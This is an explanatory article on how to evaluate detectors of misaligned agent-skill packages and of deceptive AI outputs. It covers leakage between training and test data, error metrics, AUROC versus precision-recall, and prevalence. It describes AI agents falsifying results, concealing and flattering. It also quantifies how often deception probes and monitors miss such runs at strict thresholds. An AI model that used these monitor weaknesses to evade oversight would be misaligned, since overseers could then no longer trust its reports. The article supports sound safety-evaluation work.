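# Evaluating misalignment detectors: metrics, data splits and leakage between training stages and the test set

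## What a misalignment detector is and how it is trained and tested

A misalignment detector is a model that labels an item as aligned or misaligned. The item may be a software package, which counts as misaligned when its contents do not match its description. It may also be an AI model's reply or action, which counts as misaligned when, for instance, it deceives the user or helps with something dangerous. Most detectors score each item and flag it when the score passes a chosen threshold. A marketplace can run a detector on every upload, or an AI company on every conversation, so that people need to read only the flagged items.

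Researchers test a detector by running it on labelled items that weren't used to build it and counting the errors. This count can be misleading for two reasons. Misaligned items are often a small minority, so a detector can miss most of them and still get most labels right. And a detector built on a large language model goes through several rounds of training, any of which may have included the test items.

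### Two kinds of detector

One kind of detector compares what an artefact claims with what it contains. The idea is older than AI agents. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) traces it to studies of apps, which searched app descriptions for sentences about permissions or compared the programming interfaces an app used with the category it advertised. Newer checks examine Agent Skills, which are packages of metadata, instructions and resources that an AI agent loads to perform a task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a directory with a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters; scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that an agent loads only the names and descriptions of its installed skills at startup. The agent therefore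 chooses a skill by its name and description, before it has seen the rest of the package.

Researchers do not agree on which mismatches to count. Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillConsist*, count conflicts between declared and implemented behaviour, declared behaviour that the package does not implement, and implemented behaviour that it does not declare. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, mostly leave out undeclared behaviour because they consider undocumented extras typically benign. Wu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that a skill which silently reads credentials is more dangerous than one that promises a feature it lacks. These definitions differ because the groups were asking different questions, either whether agents finish their tasks or whether a package is safe to install. Undeclared capabilities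 made up 135,187 of the 250,706 mismatches that Wu and colleagues found in a public registry of skills, so a detector could score well against one definition and badly against another.

A mismatch also doesn't establish malice or harm. Wu and colleagues used rules and a language model to sort most of their mismatches by cause, and attributed 81.1% of those to an oversight by the developer. Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks around real inconsistencies and had three language models attempt them with the original skill and with a repaired one. The agents read the skill in 97.1% of runs, but they followed the inconsistency and failed in only 30%, 24% or 12% of runs, depending on the model. For this kind of detector, "misaligned" therefore describes the package rather than what an agent will do with it.

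The other kind of detector judges a model's outputs or its internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. A guard model is a classifier that labels a conversation safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven types of failure excluded from that set, such as lying about a failed function call and extreme flattery. A linear probe computes a score as a weighted sum of activations. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* describes probes for 18 indicators of misaligned thinking. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, a linear probe on the activations from a model's written reasoning predicted an unsafe final answer better than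 any method that used the text alone.

Errors are counted the same way for both kinds of detector, and rare misalignment affects those counts in the same way. The definition of leakage and the harm done by consulting a test set too often are also the same. Exposure during pretraining can affect both kinds, since guard models and package checkers often start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Feng and colleagues concede that some of their seven failure types already appear in the underlying models' pretraining data, but they argue that models acquire most of their safety behaviour later, in post-training. Artificial mismatches, made by exchanging or altering a description, apply mainly to detectors of the first kind, because they require items whose claim can be separated from their content.

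### How PL-HCL works

*Cross-Layer Misalignment Detection in Agent Skills* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of the first kind, PL-HCL (Progressive Loading-Aware Hierarchical Contrastive Learning). It detects cross-layer misalignment, a mismatch between the claims in a package's metadata and what its instructions and resources support.

The researchers collected 273,657 listings from SkillsMP, a public marketplace, followed the links to GitHub, and obtained 264,937 packages they could normalise. Normalising a package means dividing it into three layers: metadata $M$ (name, description, tags), instructions $I$ (mostly the body of SKILL.md) and resources $R$ (scripts, configuration files, examples). More than half of the packages, 149,150, have no resource files.

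Training begins with continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of an existing language model on unlabelled text from the target domain. The model sees skill packages and learns to predict each token, or word fragment, from those before it. Nobody tells it which packages are aligned. There are two rounds:

- The short view contains metadata and instructions, up to 4,096 tokens. Of the normalised packages, 244,030 fit.
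- The full view adds the resources, up to 10,240 tokens, and 91,053 packages fit.

A total of 248,473 packages fit at least one view and were eligible for training, and 86,610 of them fit both. Zhang and colleagues split the packages and then kept a quarter of each portion to save computing time, so the model trained on only 24,190 short views and 9,106 full ones.

This stage familiarises the model with the format of skills but doesn't require it to compare a claim with anything. Contrastive training adds that comparison by teaching the model to score matched combinations above mismatched ones. Each example starts from an original package, called the anchor, and the researchers create up to three versions of it. The matched version $P=(M_i,I_i,R_i)$ is the package as published. A swap negative $N^A=(M_j,I_i,R_i)$ replaces the package's metadata with that of another package $j$. A corruption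 negative $N^B=(\widetilde M_i,I_i,R_i)$ alters the package's own metadata, for instance by rewriting a behaviour or inventing an identifier.

The model turns each layer into a vector. The score $a$ of a version is the average of three cosine similarities: metadata with instructions, metadata with resources, and instructions with resources. For each anchor, training reduces the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{a(P)/\tau}}{e^{a(P)/\tau}+e^{a(N^A)/\tau}+e^{a(N^B)/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.07,$$

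where the last term drops out if the anchor has no corruption negative. Suppose that both negatives score 0.1 below the matched version. The fraction is then about 0.68 and the loss 0.39; with a gap of 0.3 the loss falls to about 0.03. Because instructions and resources are identical in all three versions, their similarity to each other cancels out of the fraction. The loss therefore depends only on how well the metadata fits the other two layers.

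Contrastive training also has a short and a full round. The short round used 24,315 matched examples, 96,831 swap negatives and 83,293 corruption negatives. The full round used 45,881 matched examples, 161,302 swap negatives and 64,679 corruption negatives. The examples far outnumber the packages because one anchor yields several examples.

In the final test, the researchers give the trained model a skill package and ask whether its instructions and resources support its metadata. The prompt includes 0, 2 or 5 labelled examples. The model's label is whichever answer, "aligned" or "misaligned", has the higher logit (the model's internal value for that answer). One skill in the test claimed to provide a small TypeScript function but fetched a recipe from a third party's web address. Before skill training, a cybersecurity model's logit for "aligned" was 5.81 higher than its logit for "misaligned"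 on this skill. After training, the logit for "misaligned" was 1.50 higher, so the label changed.

That skill comes from the challenge set, a labelled set of realistic or difficult cases reserved for the final test. It contains 1,444 real skills, of which human annotators judged 1,150 aligned and 294 misaligned. The mismatches in training were all artificial, while those in the challenge set occurred naturally. A good result there would therefore mean that the detector had learned to do more than recognize the kind of mismatches the researchers created.

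Zhang and colleagues labelled maliciousness separately from misalignment, and the two labels often differ. A skill that steals data counts as aligned if its metadata accurately describes the theft. Of the 273 malicious skills in the challenge set, 213 are aligned, and 196 of the 294 misaligned skills are safe but misdescribed. PL-HCL would therefore be unsuitable as a marketplace's only malware filter, because its labels do not measure maliciousness.

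### What must be kept apart

The two training stages may share packages, so a skill whose text was used for continued pretraining can also serve as an anchor without harming the test. But no package may belong to more than one of these four sets: $T$, all packages that contributed text to any round of either stage; $V$, the validation packages on which researchers compare settings; $S$, the test portions of the two stages; and $C$, the challenge set.

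A swap negative contains text from two packages, the anchor and the donor of the metadata, and both belong to $T$. Each package must also keep the same assignment across rounds. Zhang and colleagues assembled their short-view and full-view pools separately, and the pools partly overlap, so drawing a fresh random split for each pool could put a package in training in one round and in the test set in the next. A challenge item that appears with its label in the final prompt can no longer be used as a test item.

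Zhang and colleagues removed exact overlaps with the challenge set from the training corpus by matching the repository owner, repository name and skill name. For detectors that judge a model's behaviour, researchers may want to keep a whole type of failure out of the training data, as well as individual test items. Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of their training conversations for the property that defined each test set, such as deceit about function calls. The language model usually reported matches in under 1% of the sample, and the researchers attributed most of those to its errors.

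Leakage occurs when training and test data are not properly separated, so that information about test items reaches training or model selection. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) gives an early definition of leakage as information about the target that should not legitimately be available. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. It also counts a test set that misrepresents the population of interest as leakage. That fault can be just as serious, but keeping training and test data separate does not fix it.

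In a detector trained like PL-HCL, leakage can take three routes:

- Unlabelled exposure occurs when the text of a test package appears in continued pretraining. The model learns no label from it, but it becomes familiar with the wording.
- Constructed pairs leak when a test package serves as an anchor or as a donor of metadata. Here something close to a label does enter, because training treats every anchor's original metadata as matched. For an aligned test package that is the right answer. For a misaligned one it is wrong, so this route can lower a detector's measured performance as well as raise it.
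- Decisions leak when researchers look at results on the test set and then choose a threshold, a prompt or a version of the model accordingly. No test item needs to enter the training data for this to happen.

### Counting right and wrong labels

Misaligned is the positive class, so a true positive is a misaligned item that the detector flags, a false positive is an aligned item that it flags, and a false negative is a misaligned item that it does not flag. The table applies these terms to the results of Foundation-Sec-8B, a cybersecurity language model, on the challenge set with two labelled examples in the prompt.

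| | Before skill training | After both stages of PL-HCL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misaligned and flagged (true positives) | 23 | 203 |
| Misaligned and passed (false negatives) | 271 | 91 |
| Aligned and flagged (false positives) | 4 | 0 |
| Aligned and passed (true negatives) | 1,146 | 1,150 |

Zhang and colleagues report the first two rows directly, and the other two can be calculated from their precision figures. Their supplement treats "aligned" as the positive class for these counts, so a false positive there is a misaligned skill that the detector missed.

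Recall is the share of misaligned items that the detector flags. It rose from 7.8% (23 of 294 skills) before training to 69.0% (203 of 294) after. The false-positive rate is the share of aligned items that the detector flags, which was about 0.35% (4 of 1,150) before training. Precision is the share of flagged items that are misaligned. It was 85% (23 of 27) before training, even though the detector missed 271 of the 294 misaligned skills.

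All of these figures are calculated at one threshold, and the recall and false-positive rate at that threshold are the detector's operating point. Moving the threshold can change them a great deal. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the allowed false-positive rate was 2%, and 18.9% when it was 1%. *AgentDecept* measured the false-positive rate on single neutral turns and recall on whole runs, so the two figures cannot go in one table like the one above.

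A package checker's score also depends on what counts as one item. Meng and colleagues scored their detector both by package and by individual inconsistency. It flagged 89.03% of the inconsistent packages but identified the right location and type of mismatch for only 58.14% of the inconsistencies that the annotators had marked.

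## Which metrics suit a task with few misaligned items

A program that labels every skill in PL-HCL's challenge set "aligned" is 79.6% accurate, because 1,150 of the 1,444 skills are aligned. Foundation-Sec-8B before skill training is 81.0% accurate, though it caught only 23 of the 294 misaligned skills. The two scores are close, and both look respectable. Other metrics work better, but each leaves something out, and some give conflicting results on this challenge set.

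### Metrics that need only the labels

Six common metrics use only the counts of true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN):

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

$$F1_{\text{mis}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},\qquad F1_{\text{al}}=\frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN},\qquad \text{macro-F1}=\frac{F1_{\text{mis}}+F1_{\text{al}}}{2}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

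$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's labels.

The next table applies these formulas to two baselines that each give every item the same label, and to Foundation-Sec-8B with two labelled examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues report the model's accuracy, misaligned-class F1, macro-F1, AUROC and average precision. The other rows are calculated from the counts.

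| | Always "aligned" | Always "misaligned" | Before skill training | After both stages of PL-HCL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.796 | 0.204 | 0.810 | 0.937 |
| F1, misaligned class | 0 | 0.338 | 0.143 | 0.817 |
| F1, aligned class | 0.887 | 0 | 0.893 | 0.962 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.443 | 0.169 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.845 |
| MCC | undefined | undefined | 0.222 | 0.800 |
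| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.778 |
| Average precision | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.362 | 0.799 |

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, and four skills in five are aligned, so it mostly measures how well a detector classifies aligned skills. With no examples in the prompt, the untrained Foundation-Sec-8B caught 4 misaligned skills and wrongly flagged 13 aligned ones. Its accuracy was 0.790, lower than that of a program that never flags anything.

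The misaligned-class F1 does not count true negatives, so adding a thousand easy aligned skills to the test would not change it if the detector flagged none of them. The F1 also depends heavily on the threshold. Flagging every skill gives an F1 of 0.338, while no model in the study scored above 0.150 without contrastive training. A low F1 can therefore come from a detector that rarely flags anything, even if its scores partly separate misaligned skills from aligned ones.

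Macro-F1 has a misleading scale. Half of it comes from the aligned class, whose F1 is 0.887 for the program that always answers "aligned" and only 0.962 for the best detector. That program therefore has a macro-F1 of roughly 0.45 on this challenge set, which might suggest that it is right about half the time, even though it never flags anything.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of aligned items that are not flagged, so a detector that gives every item the same answer scores 0.5. It does not depend on how many aligned items there are. A hypothetical detector that caught 232 of the 294 misaligned skills and wrongly flagged 115 aligned ones would have a balanced accuracy of 0.845, the same as PL-HCL's, although a third of its flags would be false alarms. The two detectors would differ on F1 and MCC, where the hypothetical one would score 0.724 and 0.65.

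The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts in the confusion matrix, and it is high only when the detector does well on both classes. If the detector gives every item the same label, the formula divides zero by zero, and software usually reports 0. The main drawback of MCC is that it is hard to convert into an estimate of reviewers' workload. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, prefer precision for this reason. A precision of 0.33 means that one flag in three is correct, and this figure can be used directly to plan reviews.

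### Metrics that need scores

AUROC and average precision measure how well a detector ranks items, without fixing a threshold. Let $s_i$ be the suspicion score of misaligned item $i$ and $s_j$ that of aligned item $j$, and let there be $n_m$ misaligned and $n_a$ aligned items. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_m n_a}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\right),\qquad \text{AP}=\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_i \text{precision}(s_i),$$

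where $\text{precision}(s_i)$ is the precision of a detector that flags everything scoring $s_i$ or more. AUROC is thus the share of misaligned–aligned pairs that the detector puts in the right order, with ties counting half.

AUROC and average precision each summarize a curve traced by lowering the threshold step by step. AUROC is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. Average precision is one way to estimate the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall.

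A second way of writing AUROC is useful for checking published results. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that it equals one minus an average false-positive rate:

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_i \text{FPR}(s_i).$$

One sets the threshold at each misaligned item's score in turn, measures the share of aligned items the detector would flag at that threshold, and then averages these shares.

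Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5 whatever share of the items is misaligned. For average precision, the chance level equals that share, the prevalence (Saito and Rehmsmeier), which is 0.204 on PL-HCL's challenge set. An average precision therefore means little without the prevalence. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of malicious skills on a set in which 77% of the skills were malicious, so the chance level was about 0.77. A static scanner, which looks for risky patterns in the text, had an average precision of 0.848 on that set, higher than PL-HCL's 0.799. But it caught only 10.5% of the malicious skills at its default threshold, and its AUROC was 0.618.

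Because neither metric fixes a threshold, neither describes the labels that a detector will actually give.

### Where PL-HCL's figures disagree

After both stages of training, Foundation-Sec-8B caught 203 misaligned skills and wrongly flagged none. If its labels and its AUROC come from the same score, those 203 skills rank above all 1,150 aligned ones. They alone contribute 203/294, or 0.690, to the AUROC. If the other 91 fell at random among the aligned skills, each would win half of its comparisons, and the AUROC would be

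$$0.690+0.310\times 0.5\approx 0.845.$$

The reported AUROC of 0.778 would require a missed skill to outrank a random aligned skill only 28% of the time, which is clearly worse than chance. The same calculation gives 27% for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that caught 191 skills with no false alarm and has a reported AUROC of 0.744.

One explanation is that the trained models are confidently wrong about the skills they miss and find them more plausible than most aligned ones. Lowering the threshold to catch more of them would then be very expensive, since the average missed skill would lie below about 72% of the aligned skills. Another is that the researchers computed AUROC from a different score. The label depends on the difference between the model's two logits, and the probability of the word "misaligned" alone could rank the skills differently. The published totals don't decide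 between these explanations, but the individual scores would. Until then 0.778 is an odd number to rely on, because someone who threw the scores away and kept only the labels would get an AUROC of 0.845. (With only two possible scores, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.)

Average precision is barely affected by the problem. The reported figure is 0.799, and ordering the 91 missed skills at random would give about 0.805. The problem is mostly in the lower part of the ranking, where changes have little effect on average precision.

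With two examples in the prompt, Qwen-3-8B, a general-purpose model with no skill training, caught 24 misaligned skills and had an F1 of 0.150, about as poor as the other untrained models. Yet its average precision was 0.643, three times the chance level and too high for a model that cannot tell the classes apart. Suppose that no threshold gave it an F1 above 0.50. Then its precision could be at most $0.5r/(2r-0.5)$ at any recall $r$ above one third, and at most 1 at lower recall. Averaging this limit over all recall levels gives 0.637, which is less than the reported 0.643. So some threshold must give Qwen-3-8B an F1 of at least 0.50, more than three times what the fixed decision rule gave it.

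Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some untrained models can rank risky skills to some extent, but argue that this ranking doesn't produce reliable labels without PL-HCL. That is true for the fixed cut-off they applied. They were right not to tune thresholds on the challenge set, but a shared cut-off favours models whose scores happen to fall on the correct sides of it. Choosing a threshold for each model on separate validation packages would have shown how much of the gain comes from the cut-off.

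A change in threshold probably doesn't explain most of the gain for Foundation-Sec-8B. Before training, the model had an AUROC of 0.487 and an average precision of 0.362, so it ranked items too poorly for any threshold to reach an F1 of 0.817. Whether a change in threshold explains most of the gain for Qwen-3-8B is unknown, because the challenge-set results include only the untrained model.

Comparisons also need the same number of examples in the prompt. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe a rise in macro-F1 from approximately 0.45 for unadapted models to between 0.87 and 0.89. The full results are less uniform:

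| Model | Examples | Caught before training | Caught after continued pretraining | Caught after both stages | Macro-F1, in the same order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 101 | 0.457, 0.511, 0.717 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 23 | 23 | 191 | 0.519, 0.520, 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 1 | 15 | 187 | 0.447, 0.494, 0.867 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 0 | 4 | 22 | 133 | 0.454, 0.512, 0.779 |
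| Foundation-Sec-8B | 2 | 23 | 24 | 203 | 0.518, 0.522, 0.889 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5 | 2 | 12 | 201 | 0.449, 0.483, 0.887 |

The jump described in the abstract appears in full only with five examples in the prompt. With two examples, the untrained models already score about 0.52, and without examples the trained ones reach only 0.72 to 0.78. Contrastive training helps a great deal in every row, so the main finding holds. Continued pretraining alone adds 16 to 18 detections out of 294 without examples, but one or none with two examples. Someone who compared the untrained model without examples to the pretrained one with two would credit the training with an improvement that came mostly from the prompt.

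Zhang and colleagues report AUROC and average precision only at each model's best setting, so it is unknown whether ranking improves by a similar amount with no examples and with five.

### Operating points

A detector can have a very high AUROC and still catch almost no misaligned items at an acceptable false-positive rate. If every misaligned item ranked just below the top 2% of the aligned items, the AUROC would be 0.98, but a threshold that allowed 1% false positives would catch no misaligned items.

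The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* comes fairly close to this. On 37 runs in which an agent had made a false claim and 295 in which it had not, its AUROC was 0.979. The table gives the share of runs caught at three thresholds:

| False positives allowed per neutral turn | Falsifying runs caught (of 37) | Runs with any of three kinds of deception caught (of 39) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
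| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The right-hand column shows a combined detector that also looks for concealment and evasive wording, with an AUROC of 0.943. Both detectors look excellent by AUROC, but they miss four in five runs at the strictest setting.

A monitor would flag whole runs, so the relevant measure is the false-positive rate per run, and the AUROC puts an upper limit on it. At the 2% setting, 16 of the 37 falsifying runs scored below the threshold. Using any of those 16 scores as the threshold instead would give a false-positive rate at least as high. If the researchers calculated AUROC over runs, as the counts suggest, the false-positive rates at the scores of all 37 runs average $1-0.979=0.021$. The rate at the actual threshold can then be no higher than $0.021\times 37/16$, or about 5% of ordinary runs. That is tolerable for some purposes, but a company that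 runs a million agent tasks a day would have up to 50,000 false alarms to read daily.

By the same reasoning, a moderate AUROC leaves the false-positive rate at a given threshold largely undetermined. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared deception probes on ten datasets and found that a standard probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. On the dataset where it did worst, a probe trained with prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697, which they describe as a substantial reduction in the false-positive burden. That probe did improve the ranking, but at that AUROC, a threshold that catches half of the deceptive replies could wrongly flag anything from none to about 61% of the honest ones. The comparison also starts from a score worse than chance. At 0.374, the standard probe usually ranked honest replies as more suspicious than deceptive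 ones, and reversing its scores would have given 0.626.

Huang and colleagues found another way that AUROC can be misleading. They asked chat models to judge the probability that each skill was malicious. GPT-5.5 had a high AUROC of 0.950, but using it to catch 99% of malicious skills would mean flagging 91.1% of benign ones. Giving it eight labelled examples raised the AUROC to 0.958 but also raised the false-positive rate to 95.7%. Letting it reason first gave an AUROC of 0.953 and a false-positive rate of 86.8%. SkillScreen, a small model they trained for the task, flagged 22.6% of benign skills at the same 99% recall.

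Reaching high recall can produce many false positives because many skills share the same score. Across 1,947 test skills, the judges' probabilities took only 13 to 60 distinct values. A judge may give its last few undetected malicious skills the same very low probability as hundreds of benign ones, so any threshold low enough to flag those malicious skills also flags the benign ones. For the judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the first thresholds to reach 95.6% and 99% recall each flagged 92.6% of benign skills.

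This doesn't show in AUROC because each tied pair counts as half right. A large group of tied items appears on the ROC curve as a straight line between two points, but no threshold produces the points in between. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe a more pessimistic convention, which ranks the negatives in a tied group first, and plotting software may use either one. With scores this coarse, the choice can change the AUROC noticeably.

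The judges would still suit an alarm that people act on immediately. At its default threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.5 caught 72.1% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of benign ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that using the model's token probabilities or asking it several times might produce finer scores.

Results also depend on when the threshold was chosen and on which data. For the comparisons at 99% recall, Huang and colleagues set each method's threshold using its own scores on the test set, so every threshold was chosen after seeing the test results. For actual decisions, they fixed SkillScreen's threshold beforehand on validation data. On the main test split, it caught 98.7% to 99.1% of malicious skills, close to the 99% target, and flagged 20.1% to 23.9% of benign ones.

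### The dispute over AUROC and precision-recall curves

Many researchers hold that precision-recall curves are better than ROC curves when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate this with a classifier that catches 60% of positives and wrongly flags 40% of negatives. Its precision is 0.6 on 10 positives and 10 negatives, but 0.33 on 5 positives and 15 negatives. The ROC point is the same in both cases, and so is the accuracy, 0.6. A reader of the ROC plot may therefore think the classifier works equally well in both cases, though two out of three flags are wrong in the second. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people tend to misread the ROC curve when negatives are plentiful, not that the curve is incorrect. With many negatives, even a small false-positive rate can mean many false alarms.

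McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule that some draw from such examples, namely that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better metric for comparing models whenever classes are imbalanced. Their argument begins with a formula that matches the one for AUROC above. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence and $q(t)$ the share of all items that score above $t$. Then

$$\text{AP}=1-(1-\pi)\,\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_i\frac{\text{FPR}(s_i)}{q(s_i)}.$$

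(They state it for the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates.) For a given dataset, $1-\pi$ is constant, so the division by $q$ is the only difference that depends on the model. A false positive therefore lowers average precision much more near the top of the ranking, where $q$ is small, than near the bottom, where $q$ is close to 1.

If a detector ranks ten items from most to least suspicious and places the only two misaligned items second and ninth, its AUROC is 0.5 and its average precision is 0.361. Moving the upper misaligned item from second to first place raises the AUROC to 0.5625 and the average precision to 0.611. Moving the lower one from ninth to eighth raises the AUROC by the same amount, but the average precision only to 0.375. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general when a misaligned item swaps places with a benign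 item ranked just above it. Every such swap raises the AUROC equally, but swaps higher in the ranking raise the area under the precision-recall curve more.

That result does not depend on class imbalance. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how people will use the scores. Where false positives are harmful, mistakes among the highest-scored items matter most, so the precision-recall area is suitable. Where missed positives are harmful, the metric should give more weight to correcting mistakes at low scores, but the precision-recall area gives more weight to correcting those at high scores. For comparing models without a specific use in mind, they see no reason to value one correction over another, which favours AUROC.

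Their other objection is that the precision-recall area can favour groups where positives are more common. If positives are rare enough in one group, and the model's scores for that group are accurate probabilities, the correction to the scores that raises this area most will almost certainly be in the other group. They simulated this with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly making whichever small change to the scores most improved the metric. Selecting changes by the precision-recall area favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups together. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and clearer where prevalence differed more.

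A marketplace could run into this problem if it chose a detector by testing on skills from both a well-kept source and a careless one. Average precision would favour the detector that improved on the careless source, and might hide a decline on the well-kept one. PL-HCL's challenge set seems less prone to this, at least when skills are grouped by its second set of labels, since 22% of the safe skills, 22% of the malicious ones and 13% of the suspicious ones are misaligned.

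The two groups of researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier consider what a reader will conclude about one finished classifier, and precision is more useful for that than the false-positive rate. McDermott and colleagues consider how to choose between models, and show that imbalance alone is no reason to prefer precision-recall curves. At a known prevalence, every point on the ROC curve corresponds to exactly one point on the precision-recall curve, so publishing either curve in full provides the same information, and the disagreement is about which single number to report.

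Often, neither AUROC nor average precision is the right metric for misalignment detection. If a few reviewers can read only the most suspicious items, average precision comes close to what they need. If a screen must let almost nothing through, both metrics can be badly misleading. In SkillScreen's test, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.950 and an average precision of 0.983, but catching 99% of malicious skills would have meant flagging nine out of ten benign ones.

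### What to report

A short set of figures covers most of these problems:

- The four counts, at a threshold fixed before the test, with a note on how the researchers chose it. Readers can calculate every label-based metric from them.
- Recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold. These are also the starting point for estimating precision at another prevalence.
- The misaligned-class F1 and macro-F1, next to the scores for always answering "aligned" and always answering "misaligned". They allow comparison with other studies, and the constant answers give the scale a floor.
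- One more operating point that fits the intended use, such as recall at a 1% false-positive rate for an alarm, or the false-positive rate at 99% recall for a screen. The unit should be the same for both rates, whether turns, runs or packages.
- AUROC and average precision, with the prevalence and the exact score used. Together with the F1 they help to tell a poor ranking from a badly placed threshold.
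- The number of distinct score values, if the scores come from a prompted judge. A small number warns that some operating points may be out of reach.
- All of the above for every model compared, with the same number of examples in the prompt, so that a change in the prompt does not pass for an effect of training.

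## What a test score implies when misalignment is rarer

About one in five skills in PL-HCL's challenge set is misaligned. The share may be far lower in a marketplace or in an AI company's daily traffic. Most of a detector's alarms could then be false, even if its error rates on aligned and misaligned items were the same as in the test, because it would check many more aligned items for each misaligned one.

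### Precision at another prevalence

Take $N$ items, of which a share $\pi$ is misaligned, and a detector with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$. It flags $r\pi N$ misaligned items and $f(1-\pi)N$ aligned ones. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a form that is easier to use:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false alarms}}=\frac{r}{f}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

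The ratio $r/f$ depends on the detector, and $\pi/(1-\pi)$ depends on the population. A fall in prevalence from 20% to 1% therefore cuts the number of correct flags per false alarm by a factor of about 25 for any detector.

Recall and the false-positive rate do not change with prevalence, because each is computed from a single class. Balanced accuracy and AUROC do not change either. F1 and average precision do, because both depend on precision. The table shows this for SkillScreen at its default threshold, where Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 95.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.3%. The last column gives average precision computed from the detector's labels alone, which equals $r\times\text{precision}+(1-r)\,\pi$, where $r$ is recall and $\pi$ is prevalence.

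| Share of malicious skills | Precision | F1, malicious class | Average precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 77% (the test set) | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.980 |
| 20% | 0.879 | 0.916 | 0.849 |
| 5% | 0.604 | 0.740 | 0.580 |
| 1% | 0.226 | 0.366 | 0.217 |
| 0.16% | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.042 |

Prevalence can even change which of two detectors scores higher. GPT-5.5 caught fewer malicious skills than SkillScreen in that test but also raised fewer false alarms. Its F1 is lower than SkillScreen's at 77% prevalence (0.837 against 0.973) but higher at 1% (0.597 against 0.366), and the two scores are equal at about 7%. That crossing point is uncertain because GPT-5.5's false-positive rate is based on three skills. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show that rankings by area under the precision-recall curve can reverse in the same way. They warn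 that researchers could pick whichever prevalence favours their method.

### What zero false alarms can show

PL-HCL's version of Foundation-Sec-8B raised no false alarm on the 1,150 aligned skills, and putting $f=0$ into the formula gives a precision of 100% at every prevalence. But a detector with a small false-positive rate could also get through 1,150 skills without an error. If the skills are independent, the chance of this is $(1-f)^{1150}$, which drops below 5% once

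$$f>1-0.05^{1/1150}\approx 0.26\%.$$

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate. When a test produces no false alarms, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of aligned items.

The next table gives PL-HCL's precision if its false-positive rate is as high as this bound and its recall is 0.69. For contrast, the table also includes a word-frequency classifier that Huang and colleagues trained to find malicious skills. On skills from sources not in its training data, that classifier had a recall of 95.6% and a false-positive rate of 62.4%.

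| Prevalence | PL-HCL, false-positive rate at the bound | Word-frequency classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 99% | 28% |
| 5% | 93% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 73% | 1.5% |
| 0.16% | 30% | 0.2% |

The word-frequency classifier has much higher recall, and its precision is 70% on its own test set, where 61% of the skills are malicious. But if only 1% of skills were malicious, it would raise about 65 false flags for each correct one.

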